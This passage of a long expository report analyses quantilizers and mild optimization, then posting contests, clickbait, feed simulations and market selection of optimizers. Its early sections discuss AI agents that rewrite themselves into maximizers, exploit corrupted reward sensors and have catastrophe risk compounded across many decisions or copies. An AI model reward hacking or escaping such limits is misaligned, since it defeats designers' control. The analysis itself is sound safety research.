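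The assumption that hidden effects can only be losses is reasonable for an AI that paints cars, since there are many ways to ruin a car and few ways to do a great deal of unnoticed good. It is much less reasonable for an AI that runs a company or plans years ahead. Taylor raised the possibility that many ordinary human actions have enormous good and bad effects, which roughly cancel out because people can't foresee them. A quantilizer might keep most of the harm and lose the benefit that offset it. MIRI lists this among the design's known weaknesses.

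Carey also tried the method on three simple computer games with deliberately flawed scores. In all three, the quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents trained to maximize the flawed score, but in two they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. They did best in a game where the theory gives no guarantee, and less well in Video Pinball, the only game in which hidden effects could only be losses. So the theorem was not a good predictor of where quantilizing would help, at least with small learned imitations of human players.

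### A maximizer with very few bits

One objection to quantilizers is that they are just tightly constrained maximizers. Up to a constant, a quantilizer scores about as high as a maximizer whose entire plan has to fit into log₂(1/q) bits. That is about 7 bits when q is 1% and 20 bits when q is one in a million.

The argument compares a quantilizer with a maximizer limited to 20 bits of output. With 20 bits, the maximizer can pick any entry from a fixed list of about a million randomly generated plans, and the best of them will typically be around the top millionth of the pool they were drawn from. Conversely, suppose the pool consists of computer programs, and each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. Any 20-bit program then makes up roughly a millionth of the pool, so a quantilizer with q at one in a million or a little less will do at least as well as the best 20-bit program.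 Many safety researchers already doubt that restricting an AI's output is enough to make it safe, so on this view quantilizing is no better.

However, the equivalence concerns scores, not the harm that quantilizers are meant to limit. A 20-bit maximizer picks the same plan every time, so an adversary can put all the hidden harm in that plan. The second half of the argument also depends on a particular kind of pool. A short program that builds a dangerous AI is fairly likely in a pool of random programs, but it might be extremely unlikely in a pool of things an accountant would do on an ordinary workday.

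The objection does hold for quantilizers that draw from simple, general-purpose pools. Dangerous plans can be common enough in such pools that the base distribution's expected harm is already high, and a ceiling of 1/q times that harm gives no protection. The bit count is also a useful measure of optimization pressure. Gillen notes that it matches Eliezer Yudkowsky's definition of optimization power, which counts how many times an agent can halve the space of possibilities.

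### Will it stay a quantilizer?

Building a maximizer can be an acceptable way for a satisficer to finish a task. A quantilizer has some protection against this. If one person in a million would respond to the task by building a maximizer, a quantilizer with q at 1% will do so at most one time in 10,000. The protection is weaker if the base distribution comes from AI engineers, who might routinely build optimizers.

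A further difficulty is that an agent with an ordinary utility function has an incentive to remove its own randomness if it can rewrite itself, because a random mixture of options is never better than the best option in it. *Infrafunctions and robust optimization*, by Alex Appel (writing as Diffractor), shows that this incentive disappears if the agent instead has a set of utility functions and judges each choice by whichever function rates it lowest.

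Let the set contain every function that is close to the score on average over the base distribution. For any single unusual option, some function in the set agrees with the score almost everywhere but gives that option a very low value. A mixture of many options has a much better worst case, because a function that gave all of them very low values would no longer be close to the score on average. The agent therefore prefers to randomize, and getting smarter gives it no reason to stop.

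A commenter on the post objected that this assumes away most of the difficulty by supposing that the score is close to the true utility. If designers had such a guarantee, the commenter argued, an ordinary quantilizer would be stable too, because plans that build a harmful optimizer would have to be very rare in the pool. But simple pools don't clearly separate plans that create optimizers from other plans, so "create an optimizer" may make up most of the top fraction. The same commenter doubted that anyone could verify a base distribution by experiment, since a good estimate would require running it many times, including its most dangerous behaviors. Human behavior is a partial exception, since people have been running that experiment for a long time, but a trained model only approximates human behavior.

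### Many decisions, many copies

If an option drawn from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, an option chosen by a quantilizer with q at 1% has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. This ceiling applies to each decision separately, so the risk still builds up over many decisions.

| Decisions | Expected catastrophes, base distribution | Ceiling for a quantilizer with q = 1% |
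|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100 |

After 10,000 decisions, the theorem no longer rules out an average of one catastrophe, whether one AI makes all the decisions or 10,000 copies make one each.

Designers can compensate by raising q, but only up to a point. To keep the expected number of catastrophes below 0.01, they need a q of at least 1% for 100 decisions and at least 10% for 1,000. At 10,000 decisions q has to be 100%, which is pure imitation, and beyond that even imitation exceeds the limit. The same quantilizer may therefore be safe as a rarely consulted adviser but unsafe as a mass-market product.

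These figures assume that harm is *additive*, meaning that the total is the sum of the harms of the individual decisions. Over T decisions, the expected total is at most T/q times the base distribution's expected harm for one decision, which is still 1/q times the expected harm of the base distribution over the same T decisions.

Some harms, however, depend on a sequence of decisions. Buying a large amount of fertilizer or buying fuel oil might be harmless alone, but the two together make a bomb. If the agent quantilizes each decision separately, it can make a particular sequence of T decisions up to (1/q)^T times as likely as it is under the base distribution. With q at 1%, that factor is 10,000 after two decisions and a million after three, which could turn a one-in-a-million sequence into a certainty.

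Taylor illustrated the gap with a game in which an agent twice names a number between 0 and 1 and wants both to be high. The base distribution is uniform, and q is 12.5%. An agent that quantilizes each number separately always picks two numbers above 0.875. Such pairs come up once in 64 tries under the base distribution, so if they cause all the harm, the agent causes 64 times as much. An agent that quantilizes the pair as a whole draws from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which are an eighth of all pairs, so it causes at most eight times as much harm as sampling from the base distribution would.

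In a more extreme example, an AI buys or sells one share every minute, with a coin toss as its base distribution. Unknown to its designers, another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million trades runs the record as a program. An AI that traded in the right pattern could launch a dangerous AI. Yet each trade would be only twice as likely as under the coin toss, so a designer who assumed additive costs would wrongly conclude that the AI was at most twice as harmful as chance. Taylor did not expect a quantilizer that handled each trade separately to produce this pattern.

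Designers could avoid the problem by quantilizing the whole sequence at once. The cap of 1/q then applies to every sequence, so it also covers harms that come from combinations of decisions. But this leaves very little optimization for each decision. Suppose there are 1,000 decisions, each with one right answer worth a point and one wrong answer worth nothing, and the base distribution gets half of them right. An agent that quantilizes each decision with q at 50% scores 1,000, while one that quantilizes the whole sequence with q at 1% averages about 542, hardly better than the base distribution's average of 500.

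The agent would also have to pick its entire sequence of actions before seeing how anything turns out, unless its options are policies that specify what to do in each situation. Gillen suggests drawing the plan one action at a time. The agent draws its first action with the probability that action has in the quantilized distribution over whole plans, then draws the second given the first, and so on. This gives the same protection as drawing the whole plan at once, and has the same limit on how much it can improve on the base distribution. The agent also needs a good estimate of how each early action affects the plans still available.

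### Quantilal control

The researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed *quantilal control*, a compromise between treating decisions separately and treating the sequence as a whole. The agent moves through a finite set of states, and each action affects which state comes next. Each state has a known reward and may also have a hidden penalty. A reference policy, such as a human's usual behavior, replaces the base distribution, and the designers assume that this policy rarely visits states with large penalties.

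For each state, we can compare the share of time that the agent spends there with the share that the reference policy spends there. (With discounting, earlier visits count for more.) An adversary who wants to do the most damage will put the whole penalty on the state where this ratio is highest. The agent therefore chooses the policy that maximizes

(average reward) − η × (highest ratio for any state)

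where η stands for how much hidden penalty the reference policy might be incurring on average.

Suppose a delivery robot spends 0.01% of its time on a staircase, where it might fall on someone, when a human operates it. If an agent with a highest ratio of 20 takes over, the robot will spend at most 20 times as much of its time there, or 0.2%, however many steps it takes to reach the staircase. An agent that quantilized each of ten successive turns with q at 50% could double the probability of a particular route to the staircase at every turn, making that route 1,024 times as likely. Quantilal control avoids this compounding because it limits how often the agent ends up in a state, rather than limiting each choice along the way.

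The method is also practical to compute, at least for small problems. Kosoy proved that the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. He also proved that, with standard discounting, the agent can decide from its current state alone. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, a quantilal one generally has to be random.

The repair works only if each harm can be assigned to a single state. In the trading example, the harm comes from the pattern of a million trades, so a state would have to include the whole record so far. There are 2^1,000,000 possible complete records, far too many to list. The repair also assumes that designers know how the environment works and how often the reference policy visits each state. Because it limits each agent's harm only to a multiple of the reference policy's harm, total harm still grows with the number of copies in use.

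### Planted options

All of these guarantees compare the quantilizer with its base distribution, so they are only as good as that distribution. Suppose someone adds planted options that make up a share s of the pool and score higher than everything else. They fill the top fraction first, so their share of the quantilizer's choices is

min(1, s/q)

For planted options that make up 0.5% of the pool, this gives:

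| Rule | Share of choices that go to planted options |
|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 100%) | 0.5% |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 5% |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 50% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5% or less | 100% |
| Maximizer | 100% |

Taylor's theorem still holds here. The quantilizer makes the planted options at most 100 times as likely as they are in the pool, and 100 times 0.5% is 50%. But this limit is useful only when the average harm in the pool is low, which is no longer true. If the planted options are the kind that cause catastrophes, the risk per decision rises from one in 10,000 to one in two.

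A quantilizer still makes the attacker work harder than a maximizer does. If a pool holds a million honest options, each equally likely to be drawn, one planted option is enough to capture every choice a maximizer makes. Capturing half of the choices takes about 5,000 planted options if q is 1%, and a million if the system draws from the whole pool. With only 1,000 honest options and q still at 1%, about five planted ones are enough to capture half. The protection also depends on what each planted option costs. Forging 5,000 job applications would once have been a lot of work, but an AI model can now write them cheaply.

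The attacker also has to know what scores well. Planted options that score no better than the rest are chosen only in proportion to their share of the pool, and those that score badly are never chosen, whereas a lottery would sometimes pick them. So a quantilizer resists crude flooding better than a lottery does, but is much more vulnerable to an attacker who knows how options are scored.

If the base distribution is a fixed model of human behavior, an outsider can't add options to it directly and would have to corrupt its training data. Gillen's way of setting q doesn't help much against either kind of attack. The generalization bound assumes that the test data resemble the options the system will face later, and an attacker who waits until after the test makes that assumption false. The designers would then use a small q because the proxy had done well on honest options, which would help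 the attacker.

### Corrupted rewards

The same arithmetic applies when the environment causes the errors in the score. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. In one example, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits when the robot stands in the shower, and then shows the highest possible reading. The paper proves that if any pattern of errors is possible, no agent can reliably do well. The robot, for instance, can't tell whether the wrong reading is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes.

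They then assumed that at most a fraction f of the states have corrupted rewards. They also assumed that good states are common, with at least half having a true reward of 0.5 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, at least 10% having 0.9 or more, and so on. Their agent explores every state, lists those with an observed reward above a threshold δ, picks one at random and stays there. In this report's terms, the agent is a satisficer that chooses at random, though Everitt and colleagues call it a quantilizing agent.

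At least a fraction 1 − δ of the states will pass the threshold, and in the worst case all the corrupted states pass too and are worth nothing. The chance of picking a corrupted state is therefore at most f/(1 − δ), and any other state on the list is worth at least δ. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, and the agent's *regret*, meaning how much reward it loses per step compared with an agent that knew the true rewards, is then at most

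1 − (1 − √f)²

If 0.1% of the states are corrupted, the regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same conditions, agents that maximize the observed reward can have a regret close to 1, and so can agents that try to correct for the corruption by reasoning about which rewards are likely to be true. But the limit on regret rises to 0.19 if 1% of the states are corrupted, and to 0.75 if 25% are. If corrupted states can fill the whole list, there is no guarantee.

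It also matters what the agent randomizes over. Suppose 99 of a robot's 100 actions lead to one corrupted state, which shows a reward of 1 but is worth nothing, and the remaining action leads to an uncorrupted state worth almost 1. A common way to add randomness is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random action otherwise. This robot would still spend nearly all its time in the corrupted state, because almost all its random actions lead there too. If it instead picked at random between the two states, it would choose the uncorrupted one half the time.

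Choosing at random among whole policies can fail in the same way. If many routes lead to one corrupted state, the list of high-scoring policies may consist almost entirely of different ways to collect the same false reward. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the policies on the list to get their rewards from separate sets of states, though they say their algorithm needs too much data and computation to be practical. A pool of posts or applications has the same weakness if one person can enter many versions of the same thing. Drawing a source first and then one of its options would remove this advantage, but only until the person found a way to pose as many different sources.

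## Models and simulations: feeds whose participants respond to the rules

The calculations so far have mostly taken the pool of options as given. But many people who post on social media want attention, and they can adapt what they post, and how often, to the platform's rule. Game theory can be used to work out where this adaptation would settle. Simulations can follow thousands of users on realistic networks, but the ones below mostly leave the adaptation out.

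### Posting as a contest

Suppose ten accounts post to a chronological feed, and a user opens it at a random moment. The top post is the latest one, so the chance that it comes from a given account equals that account's share of all posts. If one account posts twice a day and the other nine post once, the first gets 2/11, or about 18%, of the user's attention, whatever its posts are like.

Let x be the number of posts an account makes, z the total from all accounts, V the value of having all of the user's attention, and c the cost of one post. The account's net gain is

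V × x/z − c × x

Posting more pays until one extra post brings in only what it costs, which happens when

V × (z − x)/z² = c

If all n accounts face the same V and c, they all post the same amount, so z = nx and

x = V(n − 1)/(n²c)

Economists call this a Tullock contest. With ten accounts and a V of $100, it works out as follows.

| | Each post costs $1 | Each post costs 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per account | 9 | 900 |
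| Posts in total | 90 | 9,000 |
| Total spending | $90 | $90 |
| Each account's share of attention | 10% | 10% |
| Share of an account that posts 5 times regardless | 5.6% | 0.06% |

Cheaper posts don't save the accounts any money. They would all do better by posting once each, since each would still get 10% of the attention and pay almost nothing. But any account could then gain about $8 worth of attention by posting a second time, so an agreement to post only once wouldn't last.

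The account in the last row might be a newspaper that posts five stories a day. The other nine accounts respond to its restraint by posting slightly more, about 9.4 times a day each when a post costs a dollar and 987 times when it costs a cent. A user who reads fifty posts per visit will see about three of the newspaper's stories per visit in the first case and about one every 36 visits in the second. The stories are equally good in both cases, but the formula doesn't include quality.

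A lottery among posts leads to the same contest, because it also gives each account a chance equal to its share of the entries.

Altman, Kumar and colleagues (2013), in *Competition Over Timeline in Social Networks*, analyzed an earlier and more general version. Their timeline has K visible places, and an account wants at least one of its posts to be visible as much of the time as possible. An account with a share s of all posts is visible for a fraction 1 − (1 − s)^K of the time, and the equilibrium rate is

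x = K × (V/c) × (n − 1)^K / n^(K+1)

With K = 1 this is the formula above. Suppose there are ten accounts, each post costs $1, and being visible all the time is worth $100. Each account then posts 9 times if there is one visible place, about 35 times if there are ten, and fewer than 3 times if there are fifty. With ten places, each post is worth more because it stays visible longer. With fifty, an account that posts at the same rate as the others is visible more than 99% of the time, so extra posts gain it almost nothing. The expected amount of flooding therefore depends on how far users scroll and whether posters want to be present or to crowd everyone else out. Posters can also compete on timing. In Altman and Shimkin's *Strategic Posting Times over a Shared Publication Medium*, advertisers choose when to post to a list that puts recent items at the top.

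### Posters with different costs and motives

The accounts so far have been identical. Suppose instead that a careful writer spends $1 on each post, while each of two content farms spends 10 cents. If V is $100, the farms on their own will post 250 times each. The writer's first post would then get about 1/500 of the attention, worth 20 cents, so the writer won't post at all. A chronological feed can therefore keep good posts from being written, as well as making them harder to find.

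In *Efficiency of Adversarial Timeline Competition in Online Social Networks*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2016) studied the mathematically equivalent case in which accounts pay the same price but value attention differently. Some accounts may drop out in this case too. They also added a malicious account that wants no attention for itself and posts only to push its competitors' posts out of sight, as an established company might do to newcomers. Its determination, θ, is the number of dollars it will spend to destroy one dollar's worth of its competitors' attention.

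With ten identical honest accounts, the attacker stays out if θ is below 0.9, because the honest accounts already post so much that burying them isn't worth it. Above 0.9, the honest accounts keep a total share of n/(1 + nθ), where n is the number of honest accounts. When θ is 2, their share is 10/21 and the attacker takes about 52% of the feed. In the worst case, when the accounts value attention very unequally, the attacker can cut the honest accounts' total benefit to 1/(1 + θ) of what it was, or a third when θ is 2.

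In this model the accounts pay the platform for each post. Xu and colleagues prove that the attack never reduces the platform's revenue when benefits are proportional to attention, and can greatly increase it. With ten identical accounts and θ at 2, revenue rises from $90 to about $95. A platform that sells posts this way has little financial reason to stop the attacker.

### What limits the flood

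Real users can unfollow an account that posts too much. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues model this in *Game-theoretic Models of Information Overload in Social Networks*, where celebrities choose how often to post, and users value good updates but dislike getting too many. In one version, overloaded users drop some of the celebrities they follow, and in the other they leave the network. The first version doesn't always have an equilibrium in which each celebrity posts at a fixed rate, but it does if all users agree on how good each celebrity's updates are.

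Unfollowing gives chronological feeds an advantage over open queues and lotteries, where nobody can remove a persistent entrant. But it relies on users to do the screening that the feed doesn't. It also applies to whole accounts, so it is less effective against someone who can win followers for many accounts at once.

Attention may also follow the number of posts less closely than the contest assumes. On X, a user can undo a repost and repost the same post, which returns it to followers' timelines with almost no effort. In *Attentional DoS*, Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026) examined about 4.43 billion reposts of popular posts that X classified as Japanese. They found that a post's subsequent audience growth depended more on the estimated reach of the accounts that repeated it than on the number of repeats. They found no clear evidence that repeating took reach away from other posts.

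A platform can weaken the contest by making exposure rise less than proportionally with volume. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to the Italian public debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. They derive the rule assumed above for a chronological feed, that a user's exposure to each followed account is proportional to how much it posts. For the platform's own feed, exposure depends on what similar users have retweeted and on the number of posts raised to a power γ, whose fitted value was below 1 throughout.

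If γ were 0.5, an account would have to post four times as much to double its exposure. In the contest, the equilibrium rate is multiplied by γ, so each of the ten accounts would post 4.5 times instead of 9, and total spending would fall from $90 to $45. A ranked feed can therefore discourage flooding without measuring quality. Facebook's ranking also seems not to have simply rewarded volume. In *Fairness in Online Social Network Timelines* (2018), test accounts followed a set of Italian publishers, and a publisher's visibility at the top of the feed did not rise steadily with how much it posted.

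Charging for posts would also reduce the number of posts. Doubling c halves it, but total spending stays at $90 and the shares of attention don't change. *Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (Lee and Sundaram, 2026) proposes a more selective price. Software would bid on users' behalf for places in their followers' feeds, and a tax would shrink the budgets of those who post misinformation or abuse. In simulations on an observed network, the auctions gave posters 36.3% more value on average than other feed algorithms did. But the tax needs a quality score for each post, which the paper assumes is available. Posters would have a reason to game that score, so Goodhart's law would apply to it as well.

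### Clickbait against quality

Flooding is the natural way to exploit a feed that ignores merit. Under engagement ranking, posters compete on the content of each post instead, and they can do so honestly or dishonestly. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model this as a game in which each creator makes one post and chooses how much quality, q, and how much clickbait, g, to put into it. In their main example:

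- engagement = q + g
- the user's benefit = q − g/t + α
- the creator's cost = q + γg

Here t is the user's tolerance for clickbait, α is the benefit of a post that took no effort, and γ is now the cost of clickbait, which is lower than the cost of quality. A creator gets 1 point if the platform shows their post. Users ignore any post whose benefit to them is negative. The platform knows this, so it shows the most engaging of the remaining posts.

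The simplest case has two creators, free clickbait (γ = 0), and both t and α equal to 1. Each creator adds clickbait until the user's benefit falls to zero, because adding less would lower engagement for no gain. The creators then compete on quality, since a better post can carry more clickbait before the user rejects it. In equilibrium, each picks a quality at random between 0 and 1, because the other could narrowly beat any fixed choice. The better of the two posts has an average quality of 2/3.

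| How the platform chooses | Average quality shown | Average clickbait shown | User's average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest engagement | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Random, among posts with a benefit of at least zero | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Highest quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Engagement ranking produces better posts than random choice, but the clickbait cancels the whole benefit. Under random choice nobody makes any effort, so the user gets plain posts worth 1 each. Immorlica and colleagues prove that users are worse off under engagement ranking than under random choice whenever they all have the same tolerance and α is positive. If α is zero or negative, users get nothing either way.

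With two kinds of users, Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with fairly close tolerances in which engagement ranking is better for users, and cases with widely separated tolerances in which random choice is better. The theorem therefore shows that engagement ranking can be worse than random choice, but because real users vary, it doesn't establish which is better for them.

The random rule in this comparison is also much more selective than a lottery, because it draws only from posts whose benefit to the user is at least zero. In the model, the platform knows that benefit exactly, so the rule is, in the earlier terms, a satisficer with a perfect score and a threshold of zero. Suppose someone adds 18 planted posts worth −5 each to the two honest ones. The filtered draw still gives the user a benefit of 1. A draw from all 20 posts gives an average of −4.4, or 0.1 if the user can spot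 and skip the bad posts.

The rule that each creator makes exactly one post matters just as much. If creators could post as often as they liked, plain posts worth 1 each would pass the filter, and choosing among them at random would restart the posting contest. The user would be no worse off per post read, but the creators would spend their money on making more posts.

Another result is that the posts with the most clickbait also tend to be the best ones, because a creator needs quality to make up for clickbait. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a Twitter survey with 1,730 participants, using how angry the author seemed as a measure of clickbait and the number of favorites as a measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. Favorites are a doubtful measure of quality, since anger may attract them.

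The other result is that making clickbait harder to produce lowers the average quality users see, at least when all users are alike. Creators still need clickbait to win, so they put more effort into it and have less left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, because creators would then waste less effort finding out how to game them. This depends on users abandoning posts that have too much clickbait for their quality. If users can't judge that until they have clicked, creators have less reason to work on quality.

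### Randomness as a defense

Search engines traditionally rank pages by their probability of being relevant, a rule called the probability ranking principle. *The Search for Stability* (2023) notes that this gives users the best results when the set of pages is fixed. But publishers rewrite their pages to rank higher. Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland argued in *The Probability Ranking Principle is Not Optimal in Adversarial Retrieval Settings* (2015) that strict ranking can then be worse for users than a rule with some randomness.

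In a small example of how this can happen, 60 of 100 searches are about flu and 40 are about shingles. A specialist site has a flu page that helps 80% of its readers. A general medical site has time to write only one page, which would help 90% of its readers on either topic. Under strict ranking, the general site writes about flu, because its page will come first and get all 60 readers. That helps 54 people, and the 40 who search for shingles find nothing.

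Now suppose the search engine picks at random between relevant pages. A second flu page would get only 30 readers, so the general site writes about shingles and gets 40. The two sites together help 84 people. The randomness does not harm users, because each topic now has only one page to pick from.

This defense works against publishers who change their own page to rank higher, but not against publishers who add pages. If the general site can put up three copies of its flu page, a random draw will give it 45 of the 60 flu readers, which is more than it would get with a shingles page. Users are then slightly worse off than under strict ranking, because some flu readers land on the weaker page and the shingles readers still find nothing.

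Models also differ on whether strict ranking lets publishers reach a stable outcome. *The Search for Stability* models publishers who start from documents they already have, and proposes two other families of ranking rules because they lead to stable outcomes. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, 2018) proves nearly the opposite for a different model. Under strict ranking, publishers who keep making changes that benefit them always reach an equilibrium, whereas under other ranking methods they may never reach one. So a designer can't assume that making a ranking less strict will stabilize the competition.

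A second argument for randomness comes from reinforcement learning, the training of agents through rewards. Designers often *regularize* an agent's policy, meaning they penalize it for moving away from a base distribution. The rule of Marklund and colleagues, with its KL penalty and adjustable parameter λ, is one example. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans and colleagues, 2022) shows that such an agent behaves exactly as if it were preparing for an adversary who will change the rewards after seeing its policy.

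Let d(a) be the amount the adversary takes off the reward of option a (negative if it adds to the reward). The average of e^(λd(a)) over the base distribution can be at most 1, so the adversary has to raise some rewards to lower others. Suppose there are two options, equally likely under the base distribution, and λ is 1. To take 0.5 off the first, the adversary must add about 1.05 to the second. However much it adds to the second, it can't take more than about 0.69 off the first.

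An agent that always picks the first option can lose up to 0.69 because it is predictable, and its KL penalty is also 0.69. An agent that picks each option half the time has no KL penalty, and no adversary within the budget can lower its average reward.

This adversary can change scores but can't add options. If someone plants options in the pool, the base distribution changes, and the agent incurs no penalty for following it. The budget also limits how much harm the argument covers. With λ at 1, the adversary can take at most about 14 points off an option with a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution. By contrast, a quantilizer's guarantee covers a hidden loss of any size, provided that the average loss over the base distribution is low.

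### Simulated platforms

Real platforms differ from these games in how posts travel between users. Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026), in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, simulated four platform structures with 10,000 accounts each. On the TikTok-like platform, every post can reach every user. On the Twitter-like platform, posts go to followers. The Facebook-like platform combines friends, groups and pages, and users of the Reddit-like platform see posts only through the groups they belong to.

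In a simulation by Saeed and colleagues, one randomly chosen user becomes active at each of 10,000 steps and has a 45% chance of writing a new post. Otherwise the user may look through a feed of ten posts and reshare one, but only if its quality meets the user's own standard. Saeed and colleagues ran every platform with the newest posts first and again with the most reshared first. They measured quality on a scale from −1 to +1 and weighted each post by how many users saw it.

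| Structure | Quality, newest first | Quality, most reshared first | Posts seen by anyone, newest first | Posts seen by anyone, most reshared first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like | 0.364 | 0.364 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Facebook-like | 0.409 | 0.481 | 8.8% | 5.0% |
| Twitter-like | 0.423 | 0.482 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| TikTok-like | 0.382 | 0.032 | 16.9% | 0.2% |

On the Facebook-like and Twitter-like platforms, ranking by popularity slightly improved quality. A post there has to pass from user to user, and users reshare only what meets their standards, so a high count partly reflects many people's judgments. On the TikTok-like platform, the first few posts to collect reshares filled everyone's feeds and stayed there, so users saw almost nothing written later.

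Over ten runs that differed only in their random numbers, average quality on the TikTok-like platform ranged from −0.243 to 0.439 under popularity ranking. Under time order, the runs differed by only 0.083. Popularity ranking favored whichever posts happened to come first, good or bad, so the collapse to 0.032 doesn't mean that it favored bad posts.

These results depend on some unusual features of the simulation. Its popularity rule counts all reshares regardless of the post's age, which helps early posts stay on top. Real platforms also consider recency and what each user likes. The Reddit-like network had only 2,000 links, compared with about 2.3 million on the Twitter-like one. So few posts reached anyone on the Reddit-like network that the order of the feed could hardly have mattered, which makes the lack of any effect there weak evidence about real communities.

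The simulated users also never flood the feed; they write new posts at the same rate whether or not anyone sees them. On the TikTok-like platform with the newest posts first, ten posts in a row from one account would fill every user's feed. The steady quality of 0.382 under time order therefore depends on no account doing this. Under the popularity rule, someone who posted early and arranged a few reshares could hold the top places for the whole run.

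Pisani and colleagues used their fitted model of Italian Twitter to simulate a switch to a chronological feed. They counted a user as following a politician or news outlet if the user had retweeted it in the previous month. The switch reduced retweets by about 1.5 per user per month, though retweets rose in about a third of the months. Each user's attention spread over roughly one more account on average, and the audiences of different groups of accounts overlapped more. When all users switched, both improvements appeared in all 550,000 simulated comparisons.

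A milder change halved both the reward for posting often and the influence of users' similarity to one another. It raised retweets by 3.8 per user while producing about a tenth of the chronological feed's other gains.

That consistency shows only that the model's randomness doesn't change the answer. Pisani and colleagues hold the number of posts from each politician and outlet at its historical level, and they note that their model omits longer-run changes in what these accounts post. In a chronological feed, the reward for posting grows in proportion to volume instead of more slowly, so the posting contest predicts that these accounts would post more. The gains in diversity might then shrink, especially if some accounts could increase their output more easily than others.

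### Simulated users that can write

Language models can simulate users who write posts and react to what they read, instead of following a short list of rules. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a minimal platform where such users can post, repost and follow one another. It reproduced three familiar problems of social media: partisan echo chambers, a small elite with most of the influence, and extra reach for polarized voices. Larooij and Törnberg then tested six proposed remedies, from chronological feeds to "bridging" algorithms, which favor posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. The improvements were modest, and some outcomes got worse.

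The problems arose on a very simple platform, which is evidence that changing the feed alone would not help much. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulation, in which 13,835 language-model users received real posts from X over 20 time steps. It compared three ways to increase engagement with verified news: adding more of it, moving it to prominent positions in the feed, and attaching celebrity endorsements. All three worked, but moving it up the feed worked best. If real users respond in the same way, a prominent position increases engagement more than extra volume does, and posters have a strong reason to compete for the top of the feed.

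It is hard to establish whether real users would respond the same way. According to Pisani and colleagues, language models predict the results of survey experiments about as accurately as human forecasters, but they overestimate the size of the effects. Checking whole societies of simulated users against real collective behavior remains an open problem. A simulation can reproduce echo chambers under the current rules through the wrong mechanisms, and its predictions about new rules may then be wrong.

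Predicting how manipulators would respond is harder still. Simulated users modeled on ordinary people don't earn money from being seen, and won't open 500 accounts to do so. Researchers can add simulated manipulators, but they must decide in advance what an attack costs, how many people will try it, and which tricks the manipulators will think of.

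## Theory: whether competition removes weak optimizers

In the models of feeds, posters compete under a rule the platform has fixed. Platforms, companies and AI developers also compete with one another, and one that holds back from optimizing may lose its users or funding to one that doesn't. Economists have long asked whether markets remove firms that fail to maximize profit.

### The selection argument

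Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, asked how economists could predict what firms do when managers know too little to maximize anything. Suppose thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they picked at random, and only one road has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and they look far-sighted even though they picked it by luck. Similarly, the firms that remain in a market are the ones that made a profit, whatever their reasons for acting as they did.

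Long survival is also weak evidence of skill. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops once both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing.

In Alchian's account, a firm can survive without maximizing profits. It needs only positive profits, which it gets by doing better than its actual rivals, just as someone wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf". A satisficing firm is therefore safe among other satisficers until a rival tries harder.

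In 1953, Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that businesses which happen to act like maximizers will prosper and expand while the others lose resources, so economists can treat the survivors as if they had all been maximizing. This follows from Alchian's argument only if at least one of the competitors is a maximizer. Stephen Enke had argued in 1951 that intense competition makes this likely, as Blume and Easley (2007) recount in their survey of the debate, *Market Competition and Selection*.

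Sidney Winter studied how competition might remove weak optimizers, including in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (Winter, 1971). In his models with Richard Nelson, firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. According to Blume and Easley's survey, Nelson and Winter assumed fixed prices and gave every firm the same technology. Under these assumptions, the maximizers' capital grows fastest, and they come to dominate.

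Competition may take a long time to remove weak optimizers. Suppose a maximizer earns 10% a year, a satisficer earns 8%, and both start with the same capital and reinvest everything. The satisficer's share of their combined capital is still 29% after 50 years and 14% after 100. It falls to 1% only after about 250 years.

The result is also less clear-cut when prices can change. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, modeled an economy in which each firm has one owner, who can invest only in that firm and foresees prices perfectly. A maximizer drives out a rival with an equally patient owner if the maximizer's return is consistently higher. But if the owners differ in patience, the more profitable firm can disappear because its owner keeps spending the profits. Survival then depends on the return multiplied by how much the owner values next year's money.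 A firm that earns 5% for an owner who values next year's dollar at 95 cents (1.05 × 0.95 ≈ 1.00) will outlast one that earns 7% for an owner who values it at 90 cents (1.07 × 0.90 ≈ 0.96).

Friedman's conclusion can fail even if only maximizers survive. As firms grow, their output changes prices, and the new prices change which firms are most profitable. Blume and Easley give examples in which the economy cycles forever and never reaches the efficient outcome that standard theory predicts for an economy of maximizers.

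### When the maximizer goes bankrupt

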